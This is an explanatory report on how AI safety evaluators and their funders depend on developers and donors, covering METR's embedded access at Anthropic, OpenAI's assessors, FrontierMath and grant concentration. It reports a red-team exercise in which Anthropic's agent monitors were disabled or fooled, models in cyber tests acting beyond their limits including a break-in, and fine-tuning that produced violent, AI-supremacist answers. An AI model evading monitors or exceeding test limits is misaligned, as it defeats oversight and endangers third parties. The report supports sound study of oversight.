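METR's own staff also follow strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and rehearses new staff in answering awkward questions. When staff comment on a developer, they must rely only on public information and avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab is close to being able to do some task. Without such rules, rival developers would be unlikely to trust the same evaluator with their secrets. But the rules also mean that the outsiders who know most about unreleased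 models are among the most restricted in what they can say about them.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the November redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

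The worry about a roadmap is reasonable even for someone who owns no shares in Anthropic. But the same redaction could protect the public from dangerous instructions or the company from its competitors, and a reader can't tell which. Anthropic was also two weeks from its stock market listing, and METR's main published finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, may have pleased investors as well as alarmed safety researchers.

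Even so, METR criticises developers by name. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had used. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator, so the harsh review evidently didn't ruin the relationship.

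### What METR has changed

METR helped propose safety frameworks, and most major developers now have one. These frameworks are an example of the middle of the three levels of influence, a standing commitment to test. But the developers wrote the final rules and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first measures how long skilled people take to do each task, then lets the model try them all and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

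1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, and more recent models have improved faster than that. Forecasters rely heavily on the result, and developers let METR measure new models before release. But the result doesn't require developers to stop, and they can advertise to customers the same long horizon that a safety team would treat as a warning.

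METR's access has produced findings that outsiders could not have made. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore learned that its monitors were weak, but that reading a model's reasoning makes up for much of the weakness.

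It's harder to show that METR has delayed a model. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after the Hugging Face report appeared. Anthropic paused new releases less than four weeks after METR reported that the company's progress had doubled. That report may have strengthened the case for a pause, but Amodei had been arguing for slower progress since September, and Anthropic had seen the underlying data all along.

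### Evaluators with clients

OpenAI compensates its outside assessors with money or subsidised compute, and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, according to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That promise is necessary, but it covers only the current work, so an evaluator could still fear losing the next contract over a harsh report.

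Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Its work for one developer in 2025 covered simulated network attacks and the discovery of software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). That September, Irregular announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million.

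If investors value Irregular at ten times its annual sales, it needs sales of about $45 million a year to justify its valuation of about $450 million, and more for them to make a profit. Very few companies train frontier models, so several of them would have to be large customers unless Irregular finds other work. Sequoia owns part of both Irregular and Safe Superintelligence, so it could gain or lose from how a model does in a test.

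Apollo Research began in London in 2023 with charitable grants and looks for signs that models deceive the people who build them. It has tested models for several developers and worked with OpenAI to study how training might reduce such behaviour. An evaluator that helps design a remedy may later have to judge whether it works. Auditors face the same difficulty when they check accounts they helped prepare.

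Goodfire, a start-up that studies what happens inside models, has a larger conflict of interest. It is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its work. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had said no. Turning down that much money is a good sign of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to please a client that might make another offer.

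Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Congress reached much the same view about auditors after Enron. In Faculty's favour, Accenture has enough other customers that it could afford to lose this contract, while a small start-up might not.

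### When the test itself causes harm

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners, whose configurations and controls had let models act beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. Such tests often use models with weaker safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so a tester's mistake can put third parties' systems at risk.

Client funding might encourage such mistakes if evaluators compete on speed and price. The evidence for this is thin, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI had more money for precautions than any contractor. It seems more likely that the models improved faster than the test environments did. The partners also identified the incidents themselves, and evaluators willing to report their own errors are worth keeping.

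Developers and evaluators both need someone to check their tests before they run them. METR has outsiders test its security at least once a year and keeps a log of confidentiality slips and near misses. A client that wants results before a launch date has little reason to ask for more checks. The people whose systems might be attacked have strong reason to ask for them, but they aren't party to the contract.

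### OpenAI's money behind FrontierMath

Problems can also arise when a developer pays for a benchmark used to test its own models. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems meant to measure how well models reason. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

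Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set to check the results. Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have insisted on being more open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material.

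Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, but a score is useful to outsiders only if they can trust that the company didn't see the answers. The secrecy gave them a reason to doubt this just as OpenAI was advertising the result. It also denied the mathematicians an informed choice, since some might have refused to help a developer prepare a test of its own products.

Epoch now lists its larger donors and clients on its public *Funders* page and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which hired it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and work on a related set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind has also been a client.

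Donors provide most of Epoch's money. One of them, Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 and had earlier paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. This gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures, which readers can take into account.

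### Britain's AI Security Institute

Governments can pay for evaluations without relying on sales or annual appeals to donors. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it one of the largest such teams outside the AI developers. But Anthropic spent about $50 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the institute's annual budget would have covered less than two days of that spending.

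Developers give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily. One gave it an early snapshot of a model on 22 September 2025 so that it could look for behaviour such as self-preservation, according to a Future of Life Institute survey. The survey also describes terms under which evaluators could publish their own findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. Because the institute has no power to demand access, it has to stay on good terms with developers, much as METR does.

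A government institute has some advantages in that negotiation. Its staff can work with the intelligence services on threats that a private evaluator would know little about, and a developer may want to be on good terms with a government that could regulate it. The institute can also support other evaluators, and METR names it as a funder and a partner.

The UK's AI Safety Institute has to follow ministers' priorities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on dangerous capabilities, so the change did little harm to research on extreme risks. Four months later the US government dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name. A government can change an institute's mandate faster than a charity can rewrite its purpose. It may also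 hesitate to embarrass AI companies that it wants to invest in its country.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet their companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

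Anthropic said this didn't fairly describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Ideas under discussion included having the labs' employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The ban would protect secrets but make it harder for a small evaluator to compare developers or replace a client that dropped it.

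Anthropic then conceded much of this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that from mid-October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. METR's November report came from a separate project that had started earlier, and Anthropic could redact anything in it.

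OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ so much that "embedded evaluator" has become a rather loose label.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with limited redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
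| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, without confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some lessons, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It had proposed a broader survey and asked to investigate internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will go ahead only if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

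Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says they have far less access than employees. They can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He thinks Altman's original promise went much further.

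OpenAI's employees may also be cautious about what they tell evaluators. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if employees think a candid answer could get them fired. Anthropic, by contrast, says it encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

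UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison holds for day-to-day work, because METR's researchers can look around without asking for each document. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. METR's main protection is that dismissing it after an unwelcome report would make Anthropic look terrible. That protection may be quite strong, because Anthropic is a listed company that has heavily publicised its openness, but it would be weaker for a little-known evaluator.

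### Audits that a developer can't refuse

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but Illinois requires audits by law, so a developer can no longer turn away every evaluator.

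A legal requirement for audits won't do much to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor if they still pick and pay the auditor themselves. A developer could choose the firm known to be most lenient, and firms would learn that leniency brings in business, as the rating agencies did. It would be safer for a public body to assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer. The auditor would then have a reason to satisfy the public body, though that body might have political reasons for wanting a mild report.

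Auditors also need standards to check against, such as the detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results are informative about how a model behaves elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that the results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. An auditor could still check simpler facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised or released a model that had failed one of them.

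A state can also use its ordinary legal powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that an invited evaluator could only request.

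## Grant funding that depends on a few donors

Nonprofits that turn down money from AI developers have to find donors, and most of the donated money in AI safety comes through one organisation. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has no vote on who runs the nonprofits it supports, but some of them would have to lay off most of their staff if it stopped funding them.

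### How much donors give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that also makes grants, estimates how much each main funder gave. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, was second with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money then came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was third with $35 million.

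The $409 million covers all giving by two of Coefficient's funds, including some for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a total of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people). Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety alone.

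| What counts as Coefficient's giving in 2025 | Coefficient | All listed funders | Coefficient's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything from the two funds | $409 million | $566 million | 72% |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | $508 million | 69% |
| Technical safety only | $157 million | $314 million | 50% |

The figure in the bottom row is too low because it still counts other funders' grants for policy and training. If half of those funders' money went to policy and training, Coefficient's share of technical research would be about 67%, which is probably a fair estimate for the year.

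Other counting choices matter less. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI at 86% of SFF's giving, so leaving out its non-AI grants lowers the total by only $5 million. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient supports organisations that make their own grants. Some of Coefficient's grants are also missing from its public database, and it sometimes changes the dates or categories of grants listed there. Its 2025 total for one fund fell by $12 million in two weeks.

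Manifund's forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient giving $1 billion, or 54%. The apparent rapid diversification depends partly on a $250 million guess for the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published its AI grants. Without that guess, Coefficient's share is 62%. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, including $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so the field depends on him somewhat more than Coefficient's share suggests.

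Anthropic spent $50 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, all the listed grants of 2025 would have lasted 11 days, and the amount forecast for 2026 would last 37. Most of Anthropic's spending had nothing to do with safety, but it gives an idea of the scale of what these nonprofits are trying to study.

### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath, lists every donation of at least $70,000, nearly always with its amount. From June 2022 to October 2026 those amounts came to $50.1 million. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%.

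Coefficient's $22.7 million gift of October 2026 is ten times what all the other listed donors had given in more than four years. SFF gave $451,000 the same month, and part of that may also have been Moskovitz's money. Coefficient's share was already 93% before October, so the grant increased an existing dependence.

The list doesn't include Epoch's earnings from clients such as the hedge fund Bridgewater, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower than 96%. Donors still provide most of that income.

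Coefficient says it recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years. The October gift is almost a third of that, so it was probably the first instalment. Three years is a long time for a nonprofit to have predictable funding, and it gives Epoch some freedom to displease its donor. However, Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The other listed donors have given about half a million dollars a year on average, which would pay for about eight days of work at the new level.

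FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, has more funders. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), they include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a university research centre and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of frontier developers supports. The list doesn't show how evenly they split the funding, but it suggests that a nonprofit looking for more donors may soon take developers' money.

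### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety had a second very rich donor for less than a year. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund began giving away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that also owned part of Anthropic. The fund hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to projects on the long-term future, including AI safety.

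On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, saying that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It's still unclear how much of the $160 million went unpaid.

Some recipients also had to worry about having to return money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes reclaim payments it made earlier and use them to repay its creditors. A supplier can object that it gave the company something of equal value, but a charity usually gave nothing in return.

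Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything its American and British arms had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR later split off from, said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's estate also looked into $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety.

For example, the fund might have promised a small research group $2 million over two years, and the group might have received $1 million and spent $600,000. It would lose the second million, and if it had to return the first, it would be $600,000 short. This could happen even if the researchers had done excellent work and never met anyone from FTX.

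Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees left without funding, and SFF offered quick grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out what it could afford. Its own donors had become poorer because shares in Facebook's parent company lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022.

In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal research, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety organisations may have learned this too, but most had no alternative. Three years after losing one of their two largest donors, they got about two-thirds of their money from the other. Several new funds have opened since, and Manifund's list of funders would have been much shorter in 2022.

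### How a dominant funder can shape research

Researchers tend to propose what they think a funder will pay for. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) relays an analysis which found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had recorded for technical safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Coefficient later put its total for that year at $46 million, so the final percentage may differ. Evaluations were a sensible thing to fund, because developers were starting to use them. But researchers who thought the field should do less measuring and more explaining had few other funders to apply to.

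In 2025 Coefficient invited proposals in several research areas and made more than 200 technical grants. It has also begun to push its strongest grantees to ask for more money. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is slightly larger than the other listed funders' combined giving in 2025. If Irving's approach is wrong, the mistake will be expensive, and other researchers may have followed him before that becomes clear.

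Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warns in his annual letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out a funder's strategy. He also wants his staff to take full responsibility for whole problems, and admits that the two aims are in tension.

The length and size of grants can also affect what researchers study. Grantees that Coefficient favours get money for two or three years, but newcomers often get much less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers, typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has taken over some of this role, with grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into the field.

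A researcher with a $50,000 grant has a strong incentive to choose a question that will produce a result before the money runs out. It's hard to tell how much good work this prevents, because there is no record of the proposals researchers didn't write.

Funders in this field also share many beliefs. Coefficient is giving faster partly because its AI leadership now thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years. It says most of its grants would be worthwhile even if this took much longer, and some of its teams plan for that. But a nonprofit that triples in size because of a forecast will struggle for a few years if the forecast is wrong. Other funders may not correct the error, because they often read the same people. Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund that began in 2026, relies on 15 evaluators, several of whom are well-known writers on LessWrong.

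Grantees may keep quiet about such disagreements. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended for an alignment researcher, because of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor is entitled to do that, but other applicants now know they can lose a grant over a public remark, and that matters more when there are hardly any other funders. Epoch's promise of editorial independence is reassuring, but it can't protect Epoch from a funder who quietly decides not to renew a grant.

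Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. Partly for that reason, Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. If that's right, relying on one main donor leaves some very good projects unfunded.

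### The defence of expert funders

Coefficient's best reply is that it funded AI safety first. It began in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when the subject seemed strange to most philanthropists. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to around 100 at a time, and says that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

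Redwood Research is another of Coefficient Giving's early bets. Its chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". A committee of more cautious donors might well have rejected both projects.

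The funder chose these examples itself, which weakens them as evidence. A fair test would also count the early grants that achieved nothing and the researchers who gave up because Open Philanthropy didn't like their ideas. The success figure for MATS comes from the programme itself. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife works there, which is to his credit, but the field is small, and funders and grantees know each other well.

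Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, deserves a good deal of credit for funding the subject when few others, Tallinn among them, did. Its expertise mattered most when nobody else could tell a promising proposal from a silly one. Many more people can today, including some who have left Coefficient for nonprofits such as METR. Coefficient's good early choices are a reason to keep it as a funder, but they don't show that two-thirds of the money should go through it.

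### New money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Coefficient's most likely rivals get their money from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", according to Taylor, who didn't say how it would divide the money. Resilience covers the safety of models, but also protection against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people.

Little of this has visibly reached safety researchers. Manifund counts no AI safety grants from the Foundation in 2025. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for resilience, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients, and safety researchers had no way to apply. Across all its programmes, it had reportedly paid out nearly $200 million by late September, less than 1% of $25 billion.

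Anthropic's promises are larger still, at least on paper. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, according to the prospectus cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches these gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock can therefore send $4 million to charity. The table uses three share prices to value the fund's holding, the staff pledges as estimated by TechCrunch, and the 80% of their shares that the founders have promised to give away.

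| | At $83, the listing price | At $87.64, on 23 November | At $95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | $49 billion | $53 billion |
| Total of these three | $136 billion | $144 billion | $156 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |

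These sums could transform AI safety research even if most of the money goes elsewhere. If 5% of the $144 billion went to it, and the holders spent a tenth of that each year, researchers would get $720 million a year, more than all the listed grants of 2025 combined.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may contribute nothing to grants for safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic keeps safety research inside the business because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other things, such as large gifts to nonprofits or direct payments to people who lose work to AI. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which hasn't yet published how it will govern the fund or when the fund will pay anything out.

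The employees are a more promising source of money for safety nonprofits, since many of them care about AI safety. Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put the shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay anything to a working charity in any given year.

The founders' pledges, which the prospectus calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, are the least certain part. Founders can keep their pledges without losing control. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder keeps a say over the controlling share while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing. A founder who gave away the other 98% would still have power over the company but little left to gain from its share price.

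### When a critic's budget rises with the share price

A nonprofit that studies Anthropic could soon depend on donors whose gifts are worth more when Anthropic does well. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny will lose funding when AI shares fall, which is also when it will be needed more.

A nonprofit with an annual budget of $10 million might get $6 million of it from a foundation whose only assets are shares in one AI developer, and which gives away a tenth of their value each year. If the nonprofit published a report that made the shares fall 5%, it would lose $300,000 a year. If all AI shares halved, it would lose $3 million a year, regardless of what it had published. If the foundation took offence and stopped giving, the nonprofit would lose the full $6 million.

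The direct reward for a flattering report is tiny, since very few reports could move the price of a trillion-dollar company by 5%. A crash or an offended donor is a much greater threat to the nonprofit. Donors who own shares in a developer may also sincerely find criticism of it unfair, without thinking about their wealth. They may willingly fund harsh research on a rival, which would leave the public knowing more about OpenAI's faults than Anthropic's, or the reverse.

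TNW is right about a crash that follows a serious accident. If shares fell because AI proved less capable than investors hoped, there would be less money for scrutiny but also less to worry about.

Coefficient already has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. KSL, citing the New York Times, reports that in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit they haven't named so that they wouldn't profit personally. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the new money to flow through it. Berger says that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of the money he gives away still comes from Facebook.

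But that could change quickly. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, complains that the movement's two largest funders, Coefficient and GiveWell (which funds global health charities), now depend on the same volatile source of money.

The simplest remedy is to refuse money from AI companies and their staff. The Astralis Foundation takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and still expected to raise and give about $100 million in 2026, from well over a dozen donors. METR also turns down gifts from frontier developers' staff, but a small nonprofit that refuses such gifts may have to close.

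Pooled funds put a manager between the donor and the recipient. An Anthropic engineer who gives to such a fund doesn't choose which nonprofit gets the money and can't easily punish one for a report. The manager, who does choose, may still worry about losing the engineer's donations. Pooling also doesn't guarantee a wider range of donors, since Moskovitz and Tallinn pay for both SFF's main round and a good part of Lightcone Commons. If new donors give through Coefficient, the money will come from more people, but the same staff will still choose the projects.

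An endowment would give a nonprofit much more freedom. A nonprofit that spends $20 million a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually would need $500 million, which is less than 1% of the Public Benefit Fund. If it sold any donated Anthropic shares and diversified, Anthropic's share price and the mood of Anthropic's staff would have little effect on its budget. But donors couldn't cut off its funding if its work became bad. That may be why they rarely offer endowments, though the risk seems worth taking for two or three organisations that check developers' claims.

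Funders can also give away their own shares. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI safety companies and by default donates its stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest when it funds AI policy work.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but also the weakest, because knowing about a dependence doesn't end it. Epoch's list lets anyone see within minutes that one donor supplies nearly all the gifts Epoch receives. Coefficient's database would be more useful if it included the $160 million for Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation could start by naming the people it funds to study AI safety.

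### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, tries to use company money without giving companies direct control over researchers. It has more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

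Putting a public body in charge is much better than relying on a grant from a single developer. A researcher doesn't have to ask OpenAI for a grant before studying a weakness in OpenAI's methods. The companies also compete with each other, so they would find it hard to agree on which findings to suppress.

Manifund found no published figures for how much each backer contributed. If one company supplied £15 million, outsiders couldn't tell, and the institute would have a strong reason to keep that company happy. The institute already depends on the companies backing it for access to unreleased models.

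The project's subject makes it easier for companies to support. Every developer would like better ways to make models do what people intend, because such models are safer and easier to sell. Companies would be less willing to support a pooled fund that paid people to check whether developers keep their promises.

The project is also small, at £27 million, which is less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave Resolution. Nvidia has since promised a larger gift of compute, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift costs Nvidia less than that because Nvidia makes the chips. The gift also gets British safety researchers used to working on Nvidia's machines.

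## Small outside teams whose findings reached frontier developers

Nvidia's gift to British researchers addresses a shortage of chips that affects much safety research. But some of the outside findings that frontier developers have taken most seriously needed very little computing. In February 2025 a small team showed that training GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, solely to write bad code also made it recommend violence and talk of ruling over people. The team used a training service that OpenAI sold to any paying customer. Four months later OpenAI published its own study of the problem.

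### Bad code and malicious answers

Several of the researchers worked at Truthful AI, the Berkeley nonprofit that Owain Evans runs. He has also mentored more than 30 junior researchers, according to *Owain Evans*, a profile from the training programme MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Owain Evans research group AI evaluations research* records a grant of $1,171,120 for his new group to study whether models have dangerous capabilities, a subject broad enough to allow for unexpected findings. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 has nine authors.

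Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were violent or included claims that AI should control humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because none of the training examples had touched on these subjects.

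The best-known figure, that 20% of answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a replication by two researchers in Jerusalem. The lower figure is fairer, but it's still alarming for a model that almost never gave such answers before.

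The team also ran comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that puts a flaw in somebody's program without telling them.

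The educational comparison is less clear-cut than it first looked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, in a version of the experiment on GPT-4.1, the model gave misaligned answers 0.6% of the time in the standard test but 7.3% of the time when the prompt contained an educational cue. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought this model was fine. The problem almost disappeared when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than Claude, had written the training answers.

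OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o at the time of the original experiment, so one pass through all 6,000 examples cost about $60 if each was 400 tokens long. A graduate student could have paid for the central result, though salaries and repeated runs would have cost far more.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 models with publicly available weights, they found it consistently in only two, both very large. The models usually learned the coding task before they started to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping the training early avoided the misbehaviour and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of too much training. Their finding is useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data, but the company needs a test for misalignment to know when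 to stop. Before February 2025, few companies would have thought of running one on a coding model.

### What OpenAI could see inside GPT-4o

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), also had nine authors, but they had much better access. Unlike OpenAI's customers, they could examine GPT-4o's internal activity and experiment on a version without safety training.

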